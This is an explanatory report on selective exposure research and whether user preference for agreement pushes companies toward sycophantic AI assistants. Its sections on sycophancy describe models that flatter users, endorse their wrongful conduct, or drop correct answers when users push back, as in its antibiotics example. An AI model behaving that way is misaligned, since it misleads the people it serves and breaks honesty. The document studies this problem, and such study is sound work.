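# Selective exposure research and competitive pressure toward agreeable AI assistants

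## What selective exposure and AI sycophancy mean

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's existing beliefs, attitudes or behavior over information that challenges them. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly using articles, speeches and broadcasts. AI assistants such as ChatGPT differ from these sources because they compose each answer for the person asking and can fit it to that person's opinion. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence warrants. If users like agreement, companies that compete for them may have a reason to supply it, and selective exposure research may help predict whether users will prefer agreeable assistants.

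Suppose two people with colds ask the same assistant whether antibiotics would help. The first says he expects them to clear the cold up faster, the second says she expects them to do nothing, and the assistant agrees with each. Antibiotics do not act on the viruses that cause colds, so the first user leaves with a false belief that the assistant appeared to endorse. The second leaves with the right answer, but she would have to compare the two conversations to discover that the opposite hint would have produced the opposite reply. Arvin (2025) tested a model in a similar way, measuring how its accuracy changed when a student's message hinted at a correct or an incorrect answer. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject, including Arvin's.

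Both people in the example asked a question and got agreement without looking for it. Selective exposure would begin later, if the first user tried a second assistant, got a correction, and went back to the one that had told him he was right.

### Why dissonance predicts both seeking and avoiding

The idea that people favor agreeable information goes back at least to Francis Bacon, but the social psychologist Leon Festinger made it a research topic with his book *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Festinger called two things a person knows or believes dissonant if the opposite of one would follow from the other. The usual example is "I smoke" and "smoking will damage my health." Dissonance is unpleasant, and Festinger treated it as a drive comparable to hunger, so the more of it people have, the harder they work to reduce it.

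The amount of dissonance a person has about a belief or action depends on what share of their relevant knowledge conflicts with it, with each item weighted by importance. Suppose a smoker holds four equally important considerations, two in favor of smoking and two against, so half conflict with the habit. An article attacking the medical research adds a third consideration in favor, which lowers the conflicting share to two in five. An article reporting a new disease instead adds a third against, which raises it to three in five. The smoker therefore has a reason to read the first article and avoid the second.

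Festinger did not think people always seek agreement. Soley (1981), in *A Set Theory Investigation of the Selective Exposure Hypothesis*, a dissertation that revisited the early studies, explains that a person feels conflict before a decision and dissonance only after it. The search for information before a decision should therefore be fairly impartial. Even after a decision, someone whose dissonance has reached its maximum may seek out unwelcome information in order to change their mind. The theory thus does not predict that someone who consults an assistant while still deciding will want agreement, but it does predict this for someone who has already resigned from a job and asks whether that was wise.

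Seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement are also different acts, even if one theory predicts both. Soley cites an argument by Rhine (1967) that a reader who passes over a challenging article may have avoided it, or may simply not have been drawn to it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual experiment, in which participants state an attitude, report a behavior or make a decision, and then choose from a list of article titles or abstracts. Typically, half of these support that attitude, behavior or decision and half contradict it. A surplus of agreeing choices is called congeniality bias, but it is hard to tell from this count whether participants sought agreement or avoided disagreement. The difference matters to an AI company because a customer who enjoys agreement but tolerates correction gives it much less reason to suppress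 correction than one who quits when corrected.

Hart and colleagues explain the choices by two competing motives. Defense motivation is the wish to protect one's existing beliefs and self-image. Accuracy motivation is the wish to reach a correct conclusion, whichever side it favors. Both can influence the same person on the same day, so a single figure for "how much people like agreement" was unlikely to explain much. The researchers also mention a third motive, the wish to maintain good relations with other people, but found too little usable research to analyze it.

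### The doubts of Freedman and Sears

Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed the evidence in 1965 and were unconvinced. Soley reports that they counted three of the 14 published laboratory studies in their review as support for the hypothesis. The other eleven showed no preference, an unclear result, or a preference for information that did not support the participant.

Field studies seemed to support the hypothesis much more strongly, since the audiences of partisan messages really were lopsided. But Sears and Freedman (1967), in *Selective Exposure to Information*, argued that an audience can be biased without its members having a psychological preference for supportive information. One of their examples was a 1958 pre-election telethon by the Republican senator William Knowland, which Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to watch. They pointed out that Republicans at the time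 were also better educated on average, and that educated people watch more public affairs programs of any kind, so the difference could have arisen even if nobody in the audience was looking for agreement.

De facto exposure means seeing mostly agreeable information because of where one lives, works or looks, without having sought agreement. Repetto and Albarracín (2023), in *Attitudes in a Polarized World*, describe how this happens in the United States, where education, income and race separate people physically and also correlate with political views. As a result, people mostly talk to others who resemble them in both beliefs and circumstances. Iyengar and Hahn (2009), in *Red Media, Blue Media*, write that early research failed to separate such exposure from deliberate choice, which they consider an important theoretical limitation.

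The critique drew some good replies. Atkin (1970) found that Republicans did not watch more public affairs programs than Democrats, though Soley doubts that data from 1968 can settle what happened in 1958. A field experiment by Stempel (1961) is harder to dismiss because he arranged equivalent coverage of opposing student government candidates in a campus newspaper, so availability could not explain what students read. Among students with a favorite, 31 percent read more about their own candidate, 1 percent read more about the opponent, and about two thirds read equal amounts about both.

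Soley concluded that researchers had tested two hypotheses under one name. He found little or no evidence that people favor information supporting a decision they have just made in a laboratory, but a good deal of evidence that they favor information matching attitudes they already held. Reviewers in the mid-1980s revived the hypothesis, arguing that the bias appears more under some circumstances, such as when people are strongly committed to a view. In their 2009 meta-analysis, Hart and colleagues found that the average preference was moderate.

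Freedman and Sears were too skeptical that people prefer information that supports their views. Their argument that exposure to such information doesn't prove a preference for it has held up better, and it applies directly to AI. If the most popular assistant turns out to be agreeable, its users may have chosen it for that reason, or because it was free, capable, or already on their phones. In the second case, the agreement they receive is de facto exposure, and the assistant's popularity isn't evidence that they wanted it.

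### Four forms of sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant is insincere and wants something from powerful people. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive, which they cannot observe, and treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output. They agree less on what the pattern includes. Ye and colleagues classified the literature by whether the output responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Four forms come up often enough to distinguish.

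The antibiotics case is an example of agreement on checkable facts, and so is a model that gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. Researchers have studied this form most, presumably because they can compare the model's answer with a correct one. Of the 70 papers, 44 cover its open version.

When a model agrees with a user's opinion, there is no correct answer to check it against. A model might adjust a policy recommendation to the user's declared politics, and a critic who calls this excessive has to say how much adjustment would have been right. Atwell and colleagues (2025) compare the model's shift toward the user with the shift an ideal Bayesian reasoner would make on the same evidence. Ye and colleagues note that this moves the dispute to the choice of a rational baseline.

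Endorsement of conduct occurs when a user describes a quarrel, asks who was at fault, and is told that he behaved well. The benchmark ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, compares these endorsements with human judgments. Models endorsed actions that a community of people had judged to be wrong. This form of sycophancy is hard to place in the taxonomy because it is partly a moral opinion and partly reassurance.

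Praise is the simplest of the four. For example, a model might respond to a weak essay by complimenting its author's talent. Twelve papers cover open praise or flattery, and only one covers a subtler form, in which the model lowers its standards or defers to the user without saying anything flattering.

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* reports a coarser division from an experiment under way at MIT. In numerical sycophancy, the answer itself moves away from fact and toward the user's belief, while verbal sycophancy consists of flattery, reassurance and tone. The distinction is useful because one can occur without the other. An assistant can deliver an unwelcome truth kindly, and the MIT researchers are not convinced that the kindness does harm. This report does not count such kindness as sycophancy, because the answer goes no further toward the user than the evidence allows.

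A model can do badly on one form of sycophancy and well on another. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models back down on factual questions under pressure, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. A claim that a company's models have become "less sycophantic" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used. The market argument also needs to distinguish between forms of sycophancy, since users could easily punish factual errors while rewarding compliments.

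Experts disagree about the boundaries too. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers who had published in the area to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The researchers gave the highest rating to a model switching from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. For behavior toward a user's position, open and subtle forms received similar ratings, averaging 1.13 and 1.20. For behavior toward the person, open forms averaged 1.15, but subtle ones, such as a deferential tone or softened criticism, averaged 0.14, which is close to neutral.

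The experts behind those averages disagreed a lot. The reliability of a single expert's rating was only 0.184, which means that less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviors. The rest came from differences between experts and from noise. The average across all 106 experts had a reliability of 0.960, but pooling that many ratings produces roughly that figure even when individual raters disagree this much. Of the same experts, 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. People who publish on a problem tend to think it significant, so their disagreement over what the word covers is more informative.

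### The chain from preference to product

The argument that selective exposure leads to sycophantic products needs four claims to hold in sequence:

1. People prefer answers that agree with them.
2. They act on this preference when they choose an assistant and decide whether to keep using it.
3. Companies gain by supplying the agreement.
4. The models that companies release become more agreeable as a result.

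Selective exposure research most directly addresses the claim that users prefer sycophantic responses. Ye and colleagues found that 74.5 percent of the experts they surveyed agreed with this claim, but that is researchers' opinion about users. Better evidence comes from giving people agreeing and disagreeing answers of equal quality to the same question. The claim would fail if people rated the two alike or preferred the disagreeing answer. It would be much narrower if they preferred agreement for praise but not for facts, or if the preference disappeared once they learned that the agreeable answer was wrong.

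Liking an answer takes no effort, but changing assistants takes some and may require a new subscription. Evidence on choice therefore has to come from observing which of two assistants people pick when the two differ only in agreeableness, and whether they come back. If people enjoyed the agreeable version more but returned to both at the same rate, even a strong preference would not create competitive pressure toward agreeableness. The same would be true if price and capability far outweighed agreeableness in real decisions.

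Whether companies gain from agreeable assistants depends on the market, and economists have studied a similar question in the news business. They define slant as the distance between what a source reports and what its own evidence supports. A newspaper can sell slant to readers who enjoy it, and an assistant that confirms a user's mistake has slanted its answer in the same sense. The claim that companies gain from this would fail if agreement attracted users who brought in little money, if paying customers left over errors, or if a rival could win business by being more accurate. Companies can also make an assistant too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after a backlash from users. According to LaMontagne, they had found the model almost impossible to disagree with.

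Evidence on released models should concern the default assistant, the model as users ordinarily meet it, with no added instruction to agree or to challenge. If successive defaults scored the same or lower on a fixed set of sycophancy tests while competition for users grew, the final claim would be false. A rise in the scores would be harder to interpret. Companies train models partly on preference data, which are human ratings or comparisons of answers, and 88.7 percent of the surveyed experts consider this kind of training the primary cause of sycophancy. If raters reward agreement, even a company with no competitors could produce a sycophantic model by accident. To attribute the rise to competition, researchers would have to show that models grew more agreeable where the pressure to win users was stronger, or that companies knew about the sycophancy and kept it because it retained customers.

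## When people prefer agreeable information in experiments, and when they do not

Psychologists have tested the first claim in the chain, that people prefer answers that agree with them, more than any of the others, nearly always by having people choose from a list of agreeing and disagreeing articles. In a typical experiment from 1981, Dieter Frey had participants decide whether to extend a store manager's contract, then choose from further reading, some of which supported their decision and some of which criticized it.

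In 1961, J. S. Adams asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more to a child's development, then let them choose between speeches for each side. Most picked the speech they already agreed with. Researchers in selective exposure experiments usually offered only a few items, most often two that supported the participant's view and two that opposed it. In about two thirds of cases, they counted which items participants chose. In most of the others, they asked participants to rate how much they would like to read each item.

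### The average preference

Hart and colleagues pooled 91 of these studies from 67 reports, which they found by searching up to February 2008. The studies had just under 8,000 participants in 300 separate groups. Each study had to relate people's choices to a prior attitude, belief or behavior, rather than to their mood or personality. It had to measure what people chose, rather than what they remembered or how they interpreted it. It also had to offer information on both sides, a rule that removed 15 articles. If a study offered Nixon's supporters only articles hostile to him, for example, researchers could not tell whether those who skipped the articles were avoiding hostile news or skipped most news. Hart and colleagues also excluded studies of groups searching together, and seven articles that gave too few statistics to calculate an effect.

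The meta-analysis also excludes studies of which questions people choose to ask, because even a leading question can get an unwelcome answer. For example, someone who wants to know whether a new acquaintance is an extravert might ask whether she enjoys parties, which invites a yes, or whether she enjoys time alone, which invites a no. Asking questions is most of what people do with an AI assistant, so the meta-analysis covers only part of the relevant behavior.

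The average effect was d = 0.36, meaning that people preferred information that agreed with their views over information that challenged them by 0.36 standard deviations. If interest ratings had a standard deviation of two points, participants would rate the agreeing items about 0.7 points higher.

Most of the experiments counted choices, though, so it helps to turn d into odds. Multiplying d by π/√3, the standard deviation of a standard logistic distribution, converts it to the natural logarithm of an odds ratio. Exponentiating then removes the logarithm:

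ln(odds ratio) = 0.36 × π/√3 = 0.36 × 1.814 = 0.653

odds ratio = e^0.653 ≈ 1.92

People were almost twice as likely to select agreeing information as challenging information, with odds of 1.92 to 1. If each person has to pick one of two articles, those odds mean that 66 percent pick the agreeing one. The University of Illinois News Bureau, in *Those unsure of own ideas more resistant to views of others* (2009), gave the figures as 67 percent for agreeing information and 33 percent for challenging information.

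The two-to-one description is accurate only when choosing one article means giving up the other. When participants could take both, Hart and colleagues calculated the odds of taking each article and divided one by the other. Suppose 60 percent of people take the agreeing article, odds of 1.5, and 44 percent take the challenging one, odds of about 0.79. The ratio is again about 1.9, even though nearly half the people took the challenging article.

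The effect also varied widely between groups. In one group, from a 1965 study by Berkowitz, it was −1.50, a strong preference for challenging information. Among smokers in a study by Brock from the same year, it was 3.32. Q, a standard measure of spread, was 1,355, when it would be near 299 if all 300 groups shared one true effect and differed only by chance. The 95 percent confidence interval around the average is narrow, from 0.34 to 0.39, because so many people took part, but the result of the next experiment could still be far from 0.36.

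Researchers who get a null result may never publish it, which would inflate the average. Hart and colleagues checked for this by plotting each effect against its sample size. If small studies with weak results were missing, the plot would have a gap where they should be, and it had no such gap. A second plot showed that the effects roughly followed the bell-shaped distribution expected of an unbiased sample. Both checks rely on judging a graph by eye, and only 15 of the 300 effects came from dissertations, theses or other unpublished documents. The seven from dissertations and theses averaged 1.00, compared with 0.35 in journals, whereas the usual worry is that unpublished effects are smaller. But four of those seven seem to come from one master's thesis, by a coauthor of the meta-analysis, so they are weak evidence of what other researchers left unpublished. The field's history is a better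 reason for confidence, because a null result was worth publishing after Freedman and Sears cast doubt on the hypothesis.

### When the preference grows

Hart and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the congeniality bias larger or smaller, once across all 300 groups and once using only studies that varied the condition themselves. The figures below come from the second comparison, which better isolates the effect of each condition. Comparisons between separate studies are harder to interpret because a study of abortion and a study of hiring decisions, for example, differ in many ways besides the condition of interest.

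| Condition | d | Compared with | d | Clear difference under random effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High commitment to the view | 0.43 | Low commitment | 0.15 | Yes |
| Topic tied to personal values | 0.80 | Topic not tied to values | 0.33 | Yes |
| Closed-minded participants | 0.69 | Open-minded participants | 0.11 | Yes |
| Low confidence in the view | 0.53 | High confidence | 0.19 | Borderline |
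| High-quality agreeing information | 0.55 | Low-quality agreeing information | −0.01 | Yes |
| High-quality challenging information | 0.38 | Low-quality challenging information | 0.13 | No |
| Outcome matters to the participant | 0.22 | Outcome does not matter | 0.28 | No |
| Agreeing information more useful | 0.54 | Challenging information more useful | −0.39 | Yes |

The last column needs some explanation. A fixed-effects analysis assumes that every study estimates the same true value, apart from differences due to the condition under test. A random-effects analysis allows the true value to vary between studies, so it needs more evidence to show a difference. Hart and colleagues relied mainly on fixed effects, which have more statistical power, but random effects are safer here because the results vary so much between studies.

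Commitment to a view is one of the better-supported conditions for preferring agreeable information. Hart and colleagues counted commitment as high when participants had defended the view to an audience, freely put effort into it, or described themselves as attached to it. In a 1978 experiment by Frey and Wicklund, some participants freely agreed to a tedious task, writing random numbers, and others had no choice. Those who had agreed wanted to read that they had chosen well, with effects between 0.50 and 1.53, while those with no choice showed little consistent preference, with effects between −0.40 and 0.47.

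The bias was also larger on subjects tied to people's lasting values, such as abortion or euthanasia. Across all 300 groups, the effect was 0.51 for such subjects and 0.24 for others. The University of Illinois News Bureau translates these figures as people choosing information they agreed with about 70 percent and 60 percent of the time. By subject, the effect was 0.48 for religion and values, 0.46 for politics, 0.36 for health and personal development, and 0.20 for business and organizational decisions. If the same pattern holds for AI, a company would gain more by agreeing with users about politics than about a spreadsheet.

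The evidence on closed-mindedness is thinner than its effect sizes suggest. Researchers measured it with questionnaires on dogmatism, authoritarianism and the tendency to repress threatening thoughts. The gap between 0.69 and 0.11 is large, but it rests on 12 groups, and closed-mindedness did not pass the random-effects test across all 300 groups. Four of the 12 groups come from a 2005 experiment by Lavine, Lodge and Freitas, in which authoritarian participants showed an effect of 0.15 normally and 0.74 after thinking about their own death. The atlas of replications kept by the open-science organization FORRT lists only one attempt to repeat this result, by Klebba and Winter (2024), in its entry *Threat, Authoritarianism, and Selective Exposure to Information*. They found that threats did not make authoritarians choose more agreeing material online. Klebba and Winter changed the setting and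 included disinformation among the choices, so this was not an exact repeat, but the atlas has no independent support for the combined effect of threat and authoritarianism.

Counterintuitively, people who were unsure of their views avoided challenges more than people who were sure, presumably because they doubted that they could answer them. Earlier reviewers had found no relationship, and the individual studies don't agree. In a 1964 experiment by Canon, less confident participants showed a much stronger preference for agreement. Freedman repeated part of that experiment the next year and found almost no difference. The master's thesis mentioned above found the opposite of Canon's result, with effects of 1.72 and 1.79 among confident people and about 1 among the rest. Hart and colleagues also point out that confidence and commitment may go together in practice, although they should have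 opposite effects on the preference for agreement. It would therefore be unwise to use confidence to predict which users will want an agreeable assistant.

The evidence on two other points about defense motivation was weaker than the theory suggests. People who had just received support for their view showed less bias (0.16) than people who had received neither support nor challenge (0.38). A prior challenge should have increased bias, but people who had been challenged also showed less (0.27). In the studies that themselves varied these conditions, the differences were not significant. Whether people could still change a decision also had no reliable effect. According to dissonance theory, people have more reason to defend a decision they cannot change, yet one of the two analyses found more bias when the decision was reversible, and that difference disappeared once Hart and colleagues controlled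 for the other conditions.

### Higher stakes did not produce balance

Motivating people to be accurate should reduce the bias, and the obvious way to do that is to make the outcome matter. In 1968, Lowe and Steiner had students choose among potential dates, with only some expecting to go on the date. Those students looked more at information against their choice. Across the whole literature, however, stakes made no clear difference. The random-effects analysis found a larger bias when outcomes mattered (0.48) than when they did not (0.33), but the gap vanished after Hart and colleagues accounted for values, since issues that affect people's lives often touch their values too. Their measure of high stakes also combined very different situations, from choosing a gift to the risk of cancer from smoking.

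People choosing on someone else's behalf do not always favor agreeable information. In a 2003 study by Jonas and Frey, participants who searched for information for their own decision favored agreeing items, with an effect of 0.36, while the effect for advisors was −0.13. An advisor has reason to find the best answer and less need to protect their ego. But in a 2005 study by Jonas and others, advisors whose choice would bind the other person showed an effect of 2.76, larger than the effect for people deciding for themselves.

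People favored agreeable information more when the opposing information was of high quality, which seemed to contradict accuracy motivation outright. Someone who wants the truth should be drawn to a strong opposing argument, whereas someone protecting a belief should avoid it and not mind a weak one. Lowin found this protective pattern in 1969. His participants preferred agreement from expert sources but disagreement from novices, perhaps because they could enjoy refuting it. The pooled data showed the same pattern, with a bias of 0.40 when the challenging information was of high quality and 0.01 when it was poor.

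This result is less damaging than it looks, because in nearly all the studies the agreeing and challenging items were of the same quality (the correlation between the two was 0.96). A larger bias in the "high-quality" studies could therefore mean that people avoided good challenges, or only that they liked good support. Two of Frey's 1981 experiments on the manager varied the expertise of each side's sources separately. An expert on the participant's own side raised the preference for agreement in every comparison, while an expert on the other side lowered it in three comparisons out of four, mostly by small amounts. This is roughly what one would expect if people respond to quality on both sides but still favor their own.

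### When people look for the other side

Participants preferred challenging information when it was more useful for their task. In his 1964 experiment, Canon told some participants to prepare for a debate, where they would need to know the opponent's arguments, and others to write an essay defending their view, which required supporting arguments. Confident participants preparing to debate favored challenging information (−0.55), while confident essayists favored support (0.32). Freedman repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, with effects near −0.28 for debaters and 0.35 for essayists. Across all the studies, the effect was 0.54 when agreeing information was more useful and −0.39 when challenging information was. Under the same conversion as before, −0.39 means about two challenging choices for each agreeing one.

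This is the largest difference of any condition in the meta-analysis, and it easily passes the random-effects test. The size of the reversal is less certain. Challenging information was more useful for only 11 groups, and four of them come from a 1973 study by Hillis and Crano, who assigned people to prepare talks for or against abortion rights. People preparing a talk against their own position looked for arguments against it, and two of these groups reached −1.26. The simple average of the other seven groups is only about −0.11. It is safer to say that usefulness can cancel the preference for agreement, and sometimes reverse it, than to say that it reliably doubles the demand for disagreement.

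It is also debatable whether these people wanted to be accurate. Hart and colleagues treat usefulness as a sign of accuracy motivation, because accurate knowledge of the opposing case helps in a debate. But a debater can study the other side only to beat it. Lundgren and Prislin tested the motive more directly in 1998 by giving some participants an accuracy goal. This group leaned slightly toward challenging information (−0.18), but so did a control group with no special goal (−0.26). Participants who had the goal of getting along with someone else leaned that way most strongly (−0.51). Those given a reason to defend their view preferred information that agreed with it (0.42).

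Everyday cases fall between the debate and the search for truth. Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, gave the University of Illinois News Bureau the example of a buyer who loves a house and still has it inspected. The buyer would rather hear that the house is sound, but she pays for the inspection because missing a hidden defect would be worse than being disappointed. Many requests to an AI assistant are similar. A programmer who asks whether her code works would like to hear yes, but she will run the code and find out. A user who asks whether his brother was wrong to skip the wedding may never be able to check the answer that way, so he has less to lose from a comforting one.

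Hart and colleagues conclude that defense motivation is stronger than accuracy motivation. Conditions tied to defense accounted for 13 percent of the variation between groups, and those tied to accuracy added 7 percent. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because seven conditions represented defense and only two represented accuracy. Together they leave most of the variation unexplained, and chance would account for only about a fifth of the total. Someone who knew every condition in the table would still often mispredict how strongly a new group of people would prefer agreeable information.

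### Validation and belonging

Dissonance may not be the only reason people like agreement, and the theory has been challenged in recent years. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, discuss their own failure to reproduce one of its major experiments, and point out that a single failed experiment cannot disprove the theory. Researchers have measured the preference for agreeable information directly, so the evidence for it does not depend on whether dissonance explains it. But the explanation does affect which people we should expect to have the strongest preference.

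Hillman, Fowlie and MacDonald (2022) propose in *Social Verification Theory* that people want their views to be consistent with those of the people around them, both because shared views suggest that they have understood the world correctly and because shared views help them belong. On this account, reading an article that supports their views is a substitute for having another person agree with them.

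Hillman's (2024) thesis, *Miserable But Validated*, tested whether people prefer articles that support their beliefs or articles that make them feel good. Participants chose between a negative article that supported their beliefs and a positive one that contradicted them. They leaned toward the negative article, even though they expected it to lower their mood. This bias was stronger among people with more extreme beliefs. In later studies, it was also stronger after participants learned that the social consensus was against them, and after other players left them out of Cyberball, a computerized ball-tossing game that psychologists use to make people feel excluded.

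If this carries over to AI, flattery and cheerfulness may be poor guides to what users want. A pessimist might prefer an assistant that confirms things are as bad as he thought. The results also suggest that an agreeable assistant would appeal most to people who have recently faced disagreement or rejection elsewhere. Hillman tested articles, though, and these studies don't show whether agreement from software satisfies the same need as agreement from people.

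Older experiments on threat found a similar pattern, but less reliably. *Refugees in the media*, a study of need frustration and attitudes to refugees, summarizes several in which people looked for more agreement when they badly wanted certainty or had been thinking about death or terrorism. In one, by Jonas, Greenberg and Frey, reminders of death raised the effect from 0.73 to 1.50 on an issue connected to participants' worldview, but not on a made-up issue. The experiment by Lavine, Lodge and Freitas, which failed to replicate, was also about threat, so other researchers need to repeat the results on exclusion and consensus before anyone relies heavily on them.

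### Students, stakes and menus

Experiments on students making hypothetical choices are a limited guide to how other people behave, and they probably understate the preference for agreeable information. University and high school students made up 96 percent of the groups in the meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues. Their average effect was 0.35, compared with 0.66 in the few groups that included other adults. Real issues produced more bias than invented ones (0.39 and 0.28), while field and laboratory studies produced the same amount (0.36). People also showed more bias when their answers were anonymous (0.45) than when they were not (0.32), which could matter for private conversations with an assistant, but this difference disappeared once Hart and colleagues controlled for the main conditions.

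A more serious problem is that most participants lost nothing by indulging a preference. *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions* (Frimer, Skitka and Motyl, 2017) tested whether people would indulge it when doing so could cost them money. The researchers asked 202 American adults whether they supported same-sex marriage, then assigned each of them to read eight statements from the other side, answer a question about each, and enter a drawing for $10. Participants could switch to eight statements from their own side if they accepted a $7 prize instead. Sixty-three percent switched, as did 62 percent in a repeat with 245 people.

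Participants gave up $3 of a prize that they would probably not win. If one person in 202 won, the expected loss was about a cent and a half. Frimer and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that they did not tell participants the odds and had no comparison group that could choose neutral reading. The experiment shows that many people will pay something to avoid reading the other side, but not that they would pay a monthly subscription to do so. *Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time* reports a Spanish study that used the same design with arguments about helping refugees and prizes of 10 and 7 euros, so the amount at stake was no larger.

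In another study, Frimer and colleagues measured seeking agreement separately from avoiding disagreement. Before the 2015 Canadian election, they asked voters how interested they were in hearing from supporters of different parties, and compared partisans with undecided voters. Supporters of the left-wing New Democrats were more interested than undecided voters in hearing from their own side (d = 0.74) and less interested in hearing from Conservatives (d = −0.65). Conservative supporters were also more interested in hearing from their own side (d = 0.71), but they were not reliably less interested in hearing from New Democrats. In this sample of 146 people, partisans sought agreement more consistently than they avoided disagreement.

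Participants in the last of these studies said they avoided their opponents because they expected listening to take effort, frustrate them and harm their relationship with the speaker. Effort and frustration are also reasons to avoid arguing with a chatbot, but the risk to the relationship presumably matters less.

Perhaps the largest gap between these experiments and AI is that participants choose from a menu, and the same people might look open-minded or biased depending on how the researcher sets it up. The number of items can reverse the result. In experiments by Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey in 2008, people offered two pieces of information leaned toward the challenging one (an effect of −0.39 in the first study), while people offered ten leaned toward agreement (0.46). Limits on how much people may read also matter. In a 2005 experiment by Fischer and others, the effect was −0.20 among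 participants who could choose as many items as they liked and 1.65 among those told exactly how many to choose.

A menu also limits people to subjects the researcher cares about. In *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, every option concerned migration. Participants could not choose an unrelated subject, which may have exaggerated selective exposure, a limitation noted in the paper. In *Are you always ignoring attitude-challenging messages?*, an eye-tracking experiment with Chinese news readers who were not very involved in the subject, agreement with their attitudes was not the main influence on what they read.

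Even on subjects people feel strongly about, the preference for agreeable information can depend on how the material is framed. Appel, Gabel and colleagues (2025), in *Can fictional stories beat the congeniality bias?*, described stories about refugees to 1,326 people and stories about religious faith to another 1,316, and asked how willing they were to read them. Labeling a story as fiction did not reduce the bias, although the researchers had expected it to because nobody has to defend a belief against an invented character. People's attitudes predicted their interest in favorable portrayals of refugees or faith, but the bias did not appear for unfavorable portrayals. These were stated preferences, and participants did not have to read the stories they rated highly.

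People using an assistant usually judge an answer they have been given rather than choose which one to read. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) pooled experiments on a related bias, in which partisans evaluate information more favorably when it supports their side. The average effect was r = 0.245, or a d of about 0.5, close to the 0.46 that Hart and colleagues found for choices about politics. Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, as in Frimer and colleagues' data. So the preference for agreeable information does not seem to depend on being able to choose what to read, at least in politics.

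People who judge an unwelcome argument harshly may still be willing to hear it. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* describes experiments in which people often exposed themselves to arguments against their views, examined them carefully and remembered them fairly well. They could defend their attitudes by finding flaws in those arguments.

*Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias* (Buder et al., 2023) reports three experiments in which 320 German students read comments in a discussion forum and could reply to them. The more a comment conflicted with a student's attitude, the more likely the student was to reply. This effect was stronger when the forum as a whole favored the student's views, and in that setting it was associated with attitudes becoming more extreme. Replying to a comment is not the same as wanting to see more like it, but it is closer to using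 a chatbot than choosing titles from a list is. A company that measured success by the number of messages might find that occasional disagreement from its assistant kept users sending them.

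## What people read when they choose for themselves

In experiments, people chose agreeing information over challenging information with odds of almost two to one. Outside the laboratory, they don't get a balanced list of articles, and they can read about something unrelated, such as football. To find out whether they still prefer agreeing information, researchers have to record what they read over weeks or months. Asking them is unreliable. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* (2024) notes that people overreport their news use because following the news is socially desirable, and that they struggle to recall which sites they visited. Most of the researchers below therefore used software that logged the pages people opened. Nearly all of them studied American politics, one of the subjects on which Hart and colleagues found a stronger preference than average.

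### The isolation index

The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, measured how far liberals and conservatives get their news from different places. They used the isolation index, a statistic from research on racial segregation. For each outlet, they took the visitors who call themselves liberal or conservative and calculated what share were conservative. A person's conservative exposure is the average of those shares across the outlets they visit. The index is the average conservative exposure of conservatives minus that of liberals:

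isolation = Σ (Cⱼ/C × Cⱼ/Vⱼ) − Σ (Lⱼ/L × Cⱼ/Vⱼ)

Cⱼ and Lⱼ are the conservative and liberal visits to outlet j, Vⱼ is their sum, and C and L are each group's total visits. The index is 0 if both groups divide their visits among outlets in the same proportions, and 1 (100 points) if they never visit the same outlet.

Suppose there are only two news sites, one conservative and one liberal, and conservatives and liberals each make 100 visits. If everyone has the average preference found in the laboratory, each group makes 66 of its visits to the site that shares its politics. Conservatives then account for 66 percent of visits to the conservative site and 34 percent of visits to the liberal site.

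conservatives' exposure = 0.66 × 66 + 0.34 × 34 = 55.1

liberals' exposure = 0.34 × 66 + 0.66 × 34 = 44.9

isolation = 55.1 − 44.9 = 10.2 points

A two-to-one preference therefore produces an index near the bottom of the scale. In this two-site example, the index is the square of the difference between the friendly and unfriendly shares of visits (0.32² = 0.102, or about 10 on a 100-point scale), and squaring makes moderate preferences look small. For the index to reach 49, each group would have to make 85 of its 100 visits to the friendly site.

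Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated that exposure for online news in 2009 was 60.6 percent for conservatives and 53.1 percent for liberals, which gives an index of 7.5. They used audience data for 119 sites from comScore, a company that tracks the browsing of a large panel of Americans. The table gives their later figures, from the appendix to the published version (Gentzkow and Shapiro 2011).

| News source | Index | Personal contacts | Index |
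|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 1.8 | People in the same zip code | 9.4 |
| Cable television | 3.3 | Voluntary associations | 14.5 |
| Magazines | 4.7 | Work | 16.8 |
| Local newspapers | 4.8 | Neighborhood | 18.7 |
| Online news | 7.5 | Family | 24.3 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 | People they trust | 30.3 |
| | | People they discuss politics with | 39.4 |

Americans' news sources were much less divided by politics than the people around them. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers had to measure personal contacts differently. For most of these groups, a survey asked people how many acquaintances they were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal or strongly conservative, which leaves out everyone in between and relies on guesses. When Gentzkow and Shapiro instead treated the acquaintances as exposed to one another, the figure for work fell from 16.8 to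 9.1, still above the figure for online news.

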